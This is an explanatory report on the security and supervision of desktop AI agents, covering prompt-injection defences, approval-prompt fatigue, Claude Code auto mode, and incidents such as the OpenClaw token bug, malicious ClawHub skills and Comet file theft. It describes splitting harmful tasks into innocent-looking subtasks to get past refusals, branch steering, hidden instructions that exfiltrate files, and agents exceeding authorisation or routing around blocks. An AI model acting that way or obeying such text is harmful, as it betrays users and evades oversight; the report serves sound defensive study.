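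Part of the increase for Sonnet may come from the test settings, because Sonnet alone could take 15 steps, while the combined systems in the table allowed up to five subtasks of five steps each. But a further experiment suggests that dividing the work also contributed. The researchers chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but had carried out as an operator under GPT-5. The tasks led to harm 27.9% of the time when Sonnet was given the original requests again, and 79.1% of the time when it was given GPT-5's full list of subtasks instead.

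The likely explanation is that each small instruction looks harmless without the context of the whole task. "Type the username", for example, gives an operator little indication that it is logging in to a fake bank. Larger subtasks also helped the orchestrator detect the danger. In a sample of 80 tasks, it refused 5 when it had to hand out work two steps at a time and 15 when it described the whole job at once.

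Another weakness is that when the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, before much of the danger was visible. In tasks that involved setting up a software project, neither model read the setup script before running it.

These rates count a task as harmful if any of its three runs caused harm, which makes them higher than the rates for a single run. The effect is moderate for Opus 4.5. It caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, so its rate for a single run must be between 36% and 42%. The Claude models were also about a year old by late 2026. The researchers designed every task to contain a danger, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests go wrong. Some of the harms are debatable. In one task, Opus recognised a gambling site and still wrote the trading guide that the user had asked for.

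### Training models to ignore injections

Adversarial training is the defence behind most of the falling rates in system cards. An automated attacker writes injections, and the developer trains the model to finish the user's task without following them. As the model improves, the attacker looks for new weaknesses. OpenAI says it scaled up this process for Astra with GPT-Red.

GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of about 18 between Sol and Astra. However, the attacks in the test came from the same programme that OpenAI used for training, which may make the improvement look larger than it is. In its separate tests of jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules), OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in training, which gives better evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

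Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on the attacks found by a different tool. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Against three attacks that neither copy had seen, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on up to 47.5% of tasks, and the other copy on up to 27.5%.

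Those percentages are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three set-ups. The researchers think attack tools find a trick that works and then repeat it in different words. If a vendor says it trained against thousands of attacks, the number of distinct techniques among them is therefore more informative than the total.

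The same team built PIPETTE, a training system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Adaptive attackers with around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Training can make an agent so cautious that it abandons legitimate work when a document looks suspicious. PIPETTE seems to have avoided this, since Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of attack-free tasks before the training and 64.95% after it. The more basic objection is that training can make an agent rarely obey injections but can't guarantee that it never will.

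### Classifiers over inputs and actions

Besides the classifiers that scan what an agent reads, developers use action classifiers, which examine what the agent is about to do or has done.

Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without added safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The improved safeguards, which presumably include the classifiers that Anthropic runs on tool results, reduced the success rate more than switching from Sonnet to Opus did.

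Defences often keep agents from finishing users' work. In tests described by Help Net Security, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more of one type of attack than PIPETTE did. But it discarded every document it flagged, including the information the agent needed, and the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks under that attack. MirrorGuard, which monitors a desktop agent's screen and reasoning, reduced the attack success rate against one small model on a difficult part of OS-Blind from 100% to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks.

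Harm on a computer may come from a series of steps that each look normal. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore trained three small guard models to classify complete records of agents' work as safe or unsafe. They collected attack methods from 110 research papers and used them to generate 7,308 tasks. They ran tasks with OpenClaw and labelled the resulting records for training. They used the guards' mistakes on held-out records to decide which tasks to generate next.

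On a separate benchmark of hazardous tasks, the new guards averaged 82.38% accuracy, compared with 38.79% for existing guard models. They detected 90.94% of the unsafe records, compared with 20.17%. This is a clear improvement, but the accuracy figure makes the result look better than it is. The published percentages imply that 195 of the 263 records were unsafe, so flagging every record would have given 74% accuracy. They also imply that the new guards wrongly flagged about 42% of the safe records.

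The false-alarm rate might be lower in everyday use, since even the safe records in this benchmark came from agents facing hazardous tasks. BraveGuard was weaker at detecting data theft, which is one of the main dangers on a personal laptop. The experiment also tested the guards on finished records, whereas a product would have to detect the danger from a partial record, before the file left the machine.

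A reviewer that checks each action can intervene earlier. Tenten, a developer blog, quotes results from OpenAI's internal test of unintended behaviour during computer use. Codex's Auto-review setting reduced the rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. If the quoted figures are right, the reviewer prevented about 80% of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's. The failures that remain in a better model may also be harder for a reviewer to recognise. The test covered unintended behaviour in general, so it doesn't give a rate for injections.

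Hostile text can mislead a classifier too, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions would have had little to find in Rehberger's attack.

### Fixing the plan before the agent sees the screen

Another defence accepts that some model will read hostile text and limits what that text can influence. CaMeL, the design in which one model plans and another reads outside content, originally worked with tools such as a calendar or a mail connector. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) show that when an agent controls a screen, the planner can often anticipate what the screen might contain and prepare for the alternatives. Screen control had seemed incompatible with CaMeL because an agent normally looks at each new screenshot before choosing the next click.

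Suppose a user asks for her latest phone bill from the phone company's website. The system would work roughly like this.

1. The planner receives the request and a list of permitted functions, but no screenshot. It writes a complete program that includes branches for foreseeable situations, such as a cookie banner or an expired login.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts the program. When the program needs information about the screen, the interpreter asks a separate perception model to describe it.
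3. The program compares that description with a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible". A model makes the comparison under a fixed prompt and returns only whether the prediction holds, fails or is uncertain.
4. The interpreter follows the branch that the planner wrote for that answer. If the branch includes a click, the perception model supplies the coordinates.
5. The program continues in this way until it has downloaded the bill or run out of branches.

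Suppose the website contains a hidden instruction to email the user's old bills to a stranger. The perception model may process this instruction and even produce wrong output because of it. But the instruction never reaches the planner, and the program has no step that sends email. The interpreter can run only the program's steps, in an order the program allows.

Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. It holds however persuasive the injection is, because the interpreter takes no new instructions from the perception model. None of the trained defences can guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only which steps can run, not the information they use.

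#### False information on a permitted branch

An attacker can still give the perception model false information, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their main example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The program already has a branch for closing such banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and reaches the attacker's website. Every action is in the plan, but the click does not do what the planner intended.

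The original CaMeL let developers add rules about what each tool may do with each piece of data, for example a ban on sending confidential documents to outside addresses. Such rules are much harder to write for clicks, because a click at the same coordinates might close a window or confirm a payment.

One additional check compared the perception model's answer with the underlying structure of the web page, and another used a second model to confirm the answer. The page check stopped the false banner in one type of advertisement but not in another. A separate attack, which made small changes to an advertisement's pixels, got past both checks, even with settings strict enough to cause many false alarms.

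Branch steering is still more limited than an ordinary injection, because the attacker has to predict the plan and find a useful branch in it. Many plans include closing a cookie banner, so that step is an easy target. To redirect a bank transfer, the attacker would probably have to mislead the perception model several times in a consistent way, in a plan that already included a transfer.

#### How much performance remains

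Foerster and colleagues tested the design on the original OSWorld. They report that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small open model's by up to 19%. For both figures, the protected system had several attempts, while the unprotected agents appear to have had one. The table shows single-attempt and multiple-attempt results separately.

| Perception model and task set | Solved without the defence | Solved with it, one attempt | Solved with it, several attempts |
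|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the tasks it solved unprotected | 109 | 31 | 62 within five |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on 339 automatically scored tasks | 60 | 51 | 77 within three |

For Claude, the share retained on one attempt is 28%, about half the headline figure. This comparison is incomplete, because the protected system might also solve some tasks that Claude alone could not, as it did with UI-TARS. But the researchers limited the unprotected Claude to 15 steps to save money, and it scored 37.7% overall, compared with the published 58.1% with 50 steps. The loss would probably be greater if measured against the 50-step agent.

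A user benefits from five attempts only if there is a way to tell which one worked. OSWorld also restores the machine before each attempt, but on the user's own computer, a wrong click in one attempt may have changed her files before the next one starts.

The planning model affected the results more than the perception model did. On one set of 60 tasks, systems that used UI-TARS, OpenCUA or Claude for perception all solved between 65% and 68% within five attempts. Better planners could so recover some of the lost performance without weakening the guarantee. Replacing the planner's generic prompt with a better one and adding a function for checking predictions raised the number of those tasks solved within three attempts from 11 to 35.

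The extra planning adds a manageable amount of computation. A typical plan had about 41 function calls and 40 branches, many of which never ran, and the system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Having a second model confirm what was on the screen raised this to 6.57 times.

The design doesn't work for tasks whose steps are written in a document that the planner isn't allowed to read. One example is the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0, where the steps are in a PDF guide. Results from the original OSWorld may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on long jobs in which each step depends on what the agent has just read.

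### Falling attack rates and enforced limits

Anthropic and OpenAI have reported large reductions in attack success within a year, in models that people use. Those models also keep most of their usefulness, which matters because users would soon turn off a defence that blocked half their work. The evidence covers only the attacks that the companies and their contractors tried, at the number of attempts they allowed, so it doesn't establish a maximum success rate for future attacks. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

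Many security researchers think that important limits should not depend on a model's judgement. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger adaptive attacks broke published defences, and Rehberger's result fits that pattern. PromptArmor, a security company, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeed against frontier models from every provider. It sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, as the laboratories do in theirs. One successful attack disproves a claim of immunity, but it doesn't show that attacks are common or that a model hasn't improved.

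The evidence for enforced limits also has gaps. CaMeL's guarantee follows from its design, which is stronger support than any number of failed attacks if the software implements the design correctly. But the guarantee covers only control flow, and researchers have shown it for computer use in a prototype that loses a good deal of performance. Applying the same principle to a narrower limit reduces performance less. For example, a rule that an agent may never contact an unfamiliar address is easy to enforce and understand, though it will sometimes block something the user wanted.

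Google already combines the two approaches. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan outside content, further checks in the model and a separate agent that reviews proposed actions. Fixed rules outside the model also restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to because, Google says, no detector catches every injection. The document gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how well the combination works.

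The better choice for a user depends on what the agent could do if an attack succeeded. An attack success rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for an agent that sorts holiday photos from a backup, but a firm limit on payments is worth some inconvenience if the agent can move money. Even with a firm limit, the user still has to catch some errors. If an agent can only save drafts, for example, an injection can still put the wrong bank details in a draft that the user then sends.

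## How people supervise desktop agents in practice

A user supervises a desktop agent mainly by answering approval prompts, reading logs and stopping the agent when something goes wrong. All three depend on the user noticing problems. The largest body of evidence on whether users notice is Anthropic's usage data, most of which comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) warns that its findings may not carry over to other work. Programmers can run tests and restore earlier versions of their files, but someone whose agent answers her email usually can't do either.

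### Approval rates and fatigue

Claude Code users accept almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%. If 97% of requests are safe, an ideal reviewer would accept 97% of them too, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they think harder about plans, though a plan also leaves more room for differences of taste than a command that lists files.

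An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files to lose, so someone protecting family photos might do better. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the result in support of a feature that removes most prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome.

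Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have switched all prompts off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learns from past approvals could therefore infer preferences that users don't have.

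Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late reviews by the same people on open-source projects. Approval of code from AI agents rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they hadn't become more lenient in general.

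People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with monitoring. That is plausible, but interruptions could also rise because users who no longer approve each step have more unapproved work to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the data don't show how many.

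### Approving a step without understanding its effect

Suppose the shopkeeper's agent asks to run the command "python3 setup.py" to install a charting library. She approves it because she wants the library. But the command runs whatever code the file contains, and this script also deletes an older library that her stock program needs and uploads her sales file to a website. The command she approved showed neither effect, so she didn't give informed consent to them.

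*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Some reports involved both.

Checking the finished work doesn't fully solve this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. The shopkeeper's chart would look the same whether or not the script had uploaded her sales file. Screen control has the same problem. A user asked to approve a click on "Sync" in a photo program can't tell from the prompt that the program will then delete the same pictures from her phone.

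*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. This would help with simple actions such as deleting a folder. The command that runs a script doesn't show what the script will do, so the software would have to test the script in a sandbox first or limit what it can access.

### Replacing prompts with a classifier

Anthropic describes four steps in Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic check that replaces most approval prompts.

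1. Claude requests an action. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check.
2. For other actions, a classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer and blocks when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again, this time with written reasoning, and makes the final decision.
4. If the action stays blocked, Claude looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. If no user is there to ask because the session has no interface, it ends the session.

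The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or tool results. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence what the classifier approves, and a prompt injection on a web page doesn't reach it directly.

The second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%. In a task with 500 ordinary actions, it would wrongly block about two instead of 42. But it also raised the miss rate for "overeager" actions, in which Claude exceeds what the user authorised, from 6.6% to 17%. The table compares that result with other tests of auto mode.

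| Test | Number of dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | Not published | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, reported second-hand | 142 | 81% |

The 17% represents about nine actions, so the true rate for such actions could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In these cases the classifier, like the shopkeeper, took permission for a general task as permission for a particular effect.

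The last row comes from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises an outside stress test called AmPermBench. It deserves less weight than a primary report, and the test used a version of auto mode that predates the August improvements. The test's requests were also deliberately ambiguous, though vague requests are common in ordinary use. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites the same test as evidence that automated review remains imperfect.

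Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the total to 943. Human review could still be useful alongside a classifier, because a person who saw three prompts a day might read them more carefully than someone who had already seen 50.

An automated reviewer can also stop injections. In the outside test of 72 injection scenarios described earlier, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, or about 70% less often. The test provides much less evidence about auto mode, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

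According to its account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI lets common read-only commands run without asking for approval and requires review for riskier ones. Staff can approve an action once or for a whole session. Codex's logs include approval decisions, so OpenAI could presumably calculate an approval rate, but the account doesn't include one or an error rate for Auto-review.

Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says the published safety data apply specifically to Claude Code. Skipping the check on edits inside a project makes sense when version control can restore the old text, but many people keep only one copy of a contract or household budget. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's first announcement of the feature, recommended using it in isolated environments, which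 do not include personal laptops.

### Tests of people checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined computer use more directly, through three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that shows its plan, a description of each action and regular screenshots.

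In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Half of the affected participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. A log that an agent writes about itself can also repeat the agent's mistakes. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed it.

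The second study compared three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. When shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong, compared with 52% for a text that cited screenshots and 65% for a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst.

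The third study comes closest to the situation of a user who returns after a few hours, because the researchers asked participants to imagine coming back to a finished task. It compared the ordinary display with one that linked a checklist to the full record. Correct judgements rose only from 35 to 37 out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display reduced the time participants took to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The checklist may have contributed, since it gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent's record listed it as met.

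*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision on manipulative websites, such as one with a box already ticked to share the user's data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, doing eight others. They could stop the recording to reject what the agent was doing. The paper reports that people avoided more of the manipulation when supervising than when working alone in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show that they avoided more in ten, the same amount in four and less in two.

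When the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 kinds of manipulation. Supervised runs avoided those 11 at least 91% of the time, so the agent was probably responsible for much of that success. The table shows the other five kinds, where Operator stopped to ask the user when tested alone.

| Manipulation | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
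| Bad default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Each figure comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by roughly nine percentage points. Supervision seems to have helped with the first two, but people still often accepted the others. Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen. Eight found it hard to follow the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

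People are much better at catching an agent's mistakes when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt highly confident. A desktop agent can also fail visibly, with an error message, or silently, with a wrong total in a tidy spreadsheet.

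*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends screenshots, short video replays and updates grouped by goal. Screenshots would have helped with the shopping cart, where the log was wrong. Grouping actions by goal should make a record shorter. But it could encourage the overconfidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with the flowchart, so it needs testing.

### Supervision while the user is away

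The usage data contain few long unattended runs. In Anthropic's study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The company also estimated that 0.8% of the actions customers' agents took through its API were irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 actions would include four irreversible ones, and a user who is out could reasonably answer four prompts on her phone, but not 500. An agent that handles mail would probably take a higher share of irreversible actions, and the software would have to recognise each one in advance.

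Suppose the photographer leaves her agent to sort her receipts while she works at a wedding. The table shows four mistakes the agent could make and what she could do about each one that evening.

| Mistake | Can she undo it? | What the log contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives 300 files the wrong names | Yes | The old names, if the agent recorded them |
| It puts a receipt in the wrong year | Yes, if she notices | The date that the agent read |
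| It emails her accountant a false total | No, but she can send a correction | The recipient and the text |
| It pays a fake invoice | Perhaps, if the bank helps | Evidence for the bank |

The log only helps the photographer explain what happened with the payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". The software therefore has to wait for approval before sending the payment, even if that takes three hours. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests pausing only the work that depends on the delayed action. The agent could keep sorting receipts in the meantime, which would give the photographer less reason to turn off the prompts.

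Participants in these user studies worked at a computer, with the agent's record or the web page in front of them, and still missed many errors. A phone prompt usually has room for less information. If it shows the accountant's address and a total of $4,310, the photographer can confirm the recipient, but she can't tell whether the agent skipped a receipt. Phone approval is therefore probably better at stopping unwanted actions than at catching wrong content.

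Some controls require the user to be present. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Operator's "watch mode", which required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. This is safer, but it removes much of the benefit of delegating the task. The same document says that approving each action is already becoming hard to sustain, and it gives several alternatives, including reviewing the plan before work begins.

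Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found people setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone about to leave the house can only set limits and plan with the agent before it acts. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so limits also have to cover the outcome and not just one way of reaching it. If the photographer blocks the Mail app, the agent may try webmail. A rule against sending anything to new recipients would cover both.

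### What three groups told NIST

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, asked for advice on securing AI agents. Like Perplexity, three other groups replied in March. Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, a policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* for the Computing Research Association, which represents research organisations. The third reply came from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit that AI companies support.

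| Topic | Future of Life Institute | Computing Research Association | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Required for irreversible or external actions | Defined roles and approval steps for code that agents write | Not discussed |
| Logs | Tamper-evident, open to the user, with plans as well as actions | Wants a way to audit agents, and says none exists yet | Not discussed |
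| AI models as supervisors | A supplement, never the main control | An open question | One part of a combination with fixed controls |
| Automatic shutdown | Monitors should be able to stop an agent themselves | Not discussed | Not discussed |

The Forum's letter focuses on security risks such as prompt injection and unsafe configuration. It doesn't mention approvals, but that doesn't mean the Forum opposes them. Mallah's proposal for automatic shutdown is the most relevant to an absent user, such as the photographer at the wedding, who might not see an alert for hours. He argues that a monitor that can only alert a person is inadequate when an agent acts faster than people respond.

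Mallah's distrust of AI supervisors is compatible with auto mode's results because the two concern different dangers. The tester study shows that a classifier can spot obvious threats better than tired people can. Mallah worries that an agent capable of deceiving people might also deceive another model, which that study didn't test. A fixed limit on payments would help in both cases.

Greenstadt and colleagues want NIST to turn "human in the loop" into specific practices that organisations can test, with criteria for when oversight is adequate. One possible measure, drawn from Anthropic's experiment, is the share of planted dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses. A company could run the same test on its own staff, using prompts from their own work.

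The NIST guidelines are voluntary, as Greenstadt and colleagues acknowledge. Mallah proposes security requirements for agents that the US government buys, and clearer liability when agents cause harm. In the European Union, the AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems will be binding once they apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards isn't enough if it leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that sorts receipts at home probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so its user would still depend mostly on the controls the vendor chose to build.

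## Reported accidents and vulnerabilities in deployed agents

Better-trained models would prevent only some of the failures reported in desktop agents. Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers and users described a bug that let a stranger take over an agent, add-ons that installed malware, hidden instructions that made agents send out private files, and an agent that deleted its owner's mail by mistake. These reports show in detail how each failure happened, but they don't show how common such failures are.

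The evidence of harm also varies across these reports. Researchers demonstrated the takeover bug and the file thefts, and the reports name no victims. Criminals published the malicious add-ons to attack real users, but the number of victims is unknown. The deleted mail is the only case in which a named owner described the loss herself.

### A takeover bug in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, runs a program called a gateway on the user's computer. The user manages the gateway from a control page in the browser, and the page identifies itself to the gateway with a token, a secret string that works like a password. In older versions, the control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it and connected to that address immediately. An attacker could therefore write a link containing the address of their own server, and when the user clicked it, the page sent the token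 to that server.

The attacker could use the token to connect to the user's real gateway, change its sandbox settings and tool rules, and run commands on the machine. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), this worked even if the gateway accepted connections only from the same computer, because the victim's browser started the connection. The attack did not involve the language model, so an agent that resisted every prompt injection would have been just as exposed.

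Sources describe the same bug under different names and severity labels. The official entry is *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. It covers OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 and gives a severity of 8.8 out of 10, which the scoring system classes as "high". SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-25253* gives the same score but calls the bug critical. GitLab's title refers to an attacker's ability to run code after one click, while Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) is named after the credential leak.

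The scoring formula shows why the official rating stops short of critical. For a flaw of this type, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

The four decimals in the first line represent an attack over a network, with low complexity, by someone who needs no account, against a user who has to do something. The second line represents a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. If the attack had needed no click, the last factor in the first line would be 0.85 instead of 0.62, and the score would be 9.8, above the 9.0 threshold for Critical. Many people would click on a link without much thought, so SOCRadar's use of "critical" is defensible as ordinary English, but it isn't the official rating.

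The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fix came out on 30 January and quotes an advisory in which Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, confirmed the flaw. Snyk credits André Baptista and Mav Levin with finding it. MITRE published its catalogue entry on 1 February, after the fix was available. On 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note that listed a proof of concept (a working demonstration) but no known attacks. The note doesn't cover any later attacks on people who hadn't updated. OpenClaw runs on users' own machines, so each user had to install the new version, and updating may not cancel a token that an attacker has already copied.

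### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that adds an ability to an agent. OpenClaw users share skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub. Koi (2026), a security company, checked all 2,857 skills there at the start of February and judged 341 of them (about 12%) malicious. It attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

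In an update on 16 February, Koi raised its total of malicious skills to 824, when ClawHub had over 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen below 8%. The 824 may include skills that ClawHub had already removed, so the share still available may have been lower. Some accounts give a total of 1,184, but that figure isn't in Koi's original audit or its update, so comparing it with the 2,857 skills in the first count would be misleading. Koi's counts by category in the original audit add up to 345, slightly more than its total, which suggests that some categories overlap or that Koi miscounted a few skills.

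These shares don't measure a user's chance of installing malware, because people don't pick skills at random and much of the campaign consisted of near-copies whose names differed only in a few random letters. If people did pick at random from the first catalogue, someone who installed five skills would have a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious one. Installation counts would be a much better measure of the risk, but Koi doesn't report them.

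Most of the malicious skills posed as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, a YouTube video summariser or a link to Gmail and Google Calendar. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line program, to catch users who mistyped it. The documentation instructed users to install another program before using the skill. The Mac program matched Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys and files from the Desktop and Documents folders. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

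A user who followed these instructions ran the malware herself, outside any sandbox around the agent. Of the other six skills, three used a fake authentication tool, and one posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. The remaining two did what they promised, but each contained a line of code, hidden among hundreds of working ones, that gave the attacker control of the machine during normal use. A sandbox with strict network rules might have stopped those two and the weather tool, since the agent itself ran their code.

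Koi reported no confirmed victims, but it found that one attacker's server was still active, so the campaign was more than a researcher's experiment. Koi sells software that detects malicious add-ons and benefits if the problem looks large, but it published the names of all 341 skills, which lets others check its work.

Koi sent its list to ClawHub for removal. According to Secure Blink (2026), OpenClaw's creator responded by adding a feature that lets users report skills. This should help with skills that visibly misbehave, but much less with programs that copy passwords in the background, because users have nothing to notice. Koi released a scanner that compares skills with its database, so it can catch only skills that somebody has already identified. The scanner is a skill on ClawHub, and Koi's update found fake security scanners among the new malicious skills, so users have to work out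 which scanner is genuine.

### File theft through Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can read pages and click on the user's behalf. On 3 March 2026, another security company, Zenity (2026), announced PleaseFix, a group of weaknesses in such browsers, and demonstrated two attacks on Comet.

In the first, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. The victim asks Comet to accept the meeting, and the agent opens folders on her computer, reads a file and sends its contents to the attacker's website. Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does nothing beyond making an ordinary request. *PerplexedBrowser* (2026), Zenity Labs' technical report, adds that Comet displayed a warning in one version of the attack, but only after it had sent the data. In another version, the agent worked in the background and displayed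 no warning.

The second attack used the victim's password manager. If she had let Comet work with 1Password while she was signed in, injected instructions could make the agent reveal individual passwords or help the attacker take over the whole account. The attacker didn't need to break 1Password's security, because the agent was a confused deputy that could misuse access the victim had granted for other purposes.

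Both attacks were demonstrations. For the file theft, the researchers used two Google accounts of their own and a file of invented credentials. To make the attack reliable, they repeatedly revised the invitation on their own copy of Comet until it worked with many different user requests. An attacker who prepares this way may need only one attempt against the real victim. The victim's exposure would then be closer to the attack success rates that system cards report for many attempts than to the rate for one.

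Perplexity's repair took 114 days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity Labs reports the file attack |
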